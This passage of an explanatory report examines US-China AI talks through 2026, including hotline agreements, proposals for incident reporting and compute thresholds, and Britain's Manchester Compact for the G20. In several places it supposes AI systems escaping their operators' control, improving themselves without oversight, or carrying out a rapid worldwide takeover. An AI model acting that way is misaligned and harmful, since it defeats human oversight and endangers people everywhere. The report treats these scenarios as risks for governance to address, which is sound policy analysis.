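Verification is a separate problem, because even governments that wanted a deal might not know how to enforce one. Sullivan points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and that discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still. The same model may also be useful for medical research and weapons. This explanation fits the record well, since the two governments have agreed to principles and a phone line but nothing that would need inspectors.

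Discussing AI alongside trade may also have limited the results. Officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the September summit extended a truce in the trade war by two months. Negotiators settling tariffs, farm exports and AI in the same few days may leave the hardest subject for later. But the trade talks brought senior officials together regularly, and without them there might have been no AI channel.

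The last main explanation is domestic politics. At a summit in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But calling for safeguards is easier when the other country's companies are ahead, so the contrast doesn't prove that Xi is more worried.

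#### Could beliefs about speed be the cause?

The two governments have agreed to little, but that doesn't show that neither expects a fast worldwide takeover. A government could expect one and still sign nothing more than a hotline if it thought its rival would cheat on any limits to development. The same hotline might be all that a government wanted if it expected only small accidents.

Comparing 2024 with 2026 doesn't solve the problem. The United States changed presidents, AI became far more capable, and the trade war went through several rounds, so any change in beliefs about speed coincided with many other changes. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration only two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, which was hardly enough time to renegotiate anything, given that the nuclear statement took over a year.

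The negotiations might also shape officials' beliefs. An official who has concluded that no deal is possible has a motive to play down the danger, and one who wants the other side to slow down has a motive to exaggerate it.

Sullivan suggests that disagreement over how fast AI will advance could make it hard for two governments to agree on how to handle the danger. Nuclear negotiators basically knew what the weapons could do, whereas some AI experts expect decades of ordinary adoption and others expect superintelligence within a few years. The argument is plausible and comes from someone who took part in such decisions, but Sullivan doesn't claim that disagreement over speed blocked any particular deal.

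### Proposals for going further

The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks. The table compares them with what the two governments had announced by early December.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in outline |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI | No public definition |
| A working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue with a date, but no public commitment to discuss slowing down |
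| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None announced |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate announcements, neither of which mentions loss of control |

Even the full list would have committed the governments to discussing when to slow development, not to limiting it. That is probably as much as anyone could have hoped for from one meeting. After the channel itself, the most useful result might have been the definition of a "serious incident", because officials can't report one reliably until they agree on what it is.

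The proposal to publish safety research is unusual because it could work without China's cooperation. The Center for American Progress argues that American developers might gain from publishing their methods even if Chinese developers kept theirs secret, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape. Americans would gain much less if they expected the harm from a Chinese accident to stay in China. Publishing may also carry a risk, because in Stafford and colleagues' model, better safety methods can tempt developers to build more powerful systems.

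The report quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who recommends that the United States honestly show China what it is observing and how it is responding. The report therefore suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions. The briefing would somewhat embarrass the Americans, but it would be more persuasive to the Chinese than a general warning.

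GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes another set of proposals, from a think tank called the Strategic Foresight Group. The group recommends focusing on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. Developers would test their most powerful models for these dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

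Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a gradual loss of control. In a ten-day takeover, nearly a third of the available time could pass before anyone heard about it.

The group would define the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, starting at roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. That threshold may already be out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty with that threshold could miss the systems it was meant to cover, unless models were also tested for what they can do.

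Yang thinks a hotline between two capitals is the wrong model. A few states hold nuclear weapons in known places, but AI spreads more like a disease. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang would prefer an early-warning system, which would suit accidents that start small and spread in countries that neither Washington nor Beijing is watching.

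### What can other states ask for?

Most countries build no frontier AI, so they could suffer from an accident without any say over whether it happens. The September announcements do not require the United States or China to warn them.

Britain is trying to represent some of their interests. As the Prime Minister's Office explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". It has four aims:

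- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers report incidents quickly and tell governments and the public about the risks.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's reasons fit the fast scenario better than these aims do. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human control, but reporting and outside checks help most when there is time to act on them. The Compact as announced does not limit self-improving AI, though Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

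The most realistic request is probably a right to be warned. Sweden learned of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 from radiation detectors at one of its own power stations, before the Soviet government announced anything. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify any country that might be affected by a nuclear accident. A similar rule for AI would require Washington and Beijing to warn everyone at risk, as well as each other over their private line.

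States could also ask for help with testing and containment. Britain is offering other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help countries that can't examine a foreign model themselves. Buyers can protect themselves without a treaty by insisting on systems they can switch off locally, or by keeping manual backups for hospitals and power grids.

The Compact's four aims don't include compensation, although it has a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and received C$3 million. The United States, the Soviet Union and later China joined the convention. But investigators can trace a satellite much more easily than an AI that has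 copied and altered itself, and no payment would help after a worldwide takeover.

To get limits on development, these states need something the developers want. The Netherlands has this in ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters, though an American firm owns the company, and an institute whose tests developers take seriously. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham also presents Britain as an honest broker.

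But a broker can't force either side to agree. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Compact or weaken it until it changed nothing. Many of the countries that would bear the harm, such as Bolivia, are not members and would have to rely on others to speak for them.
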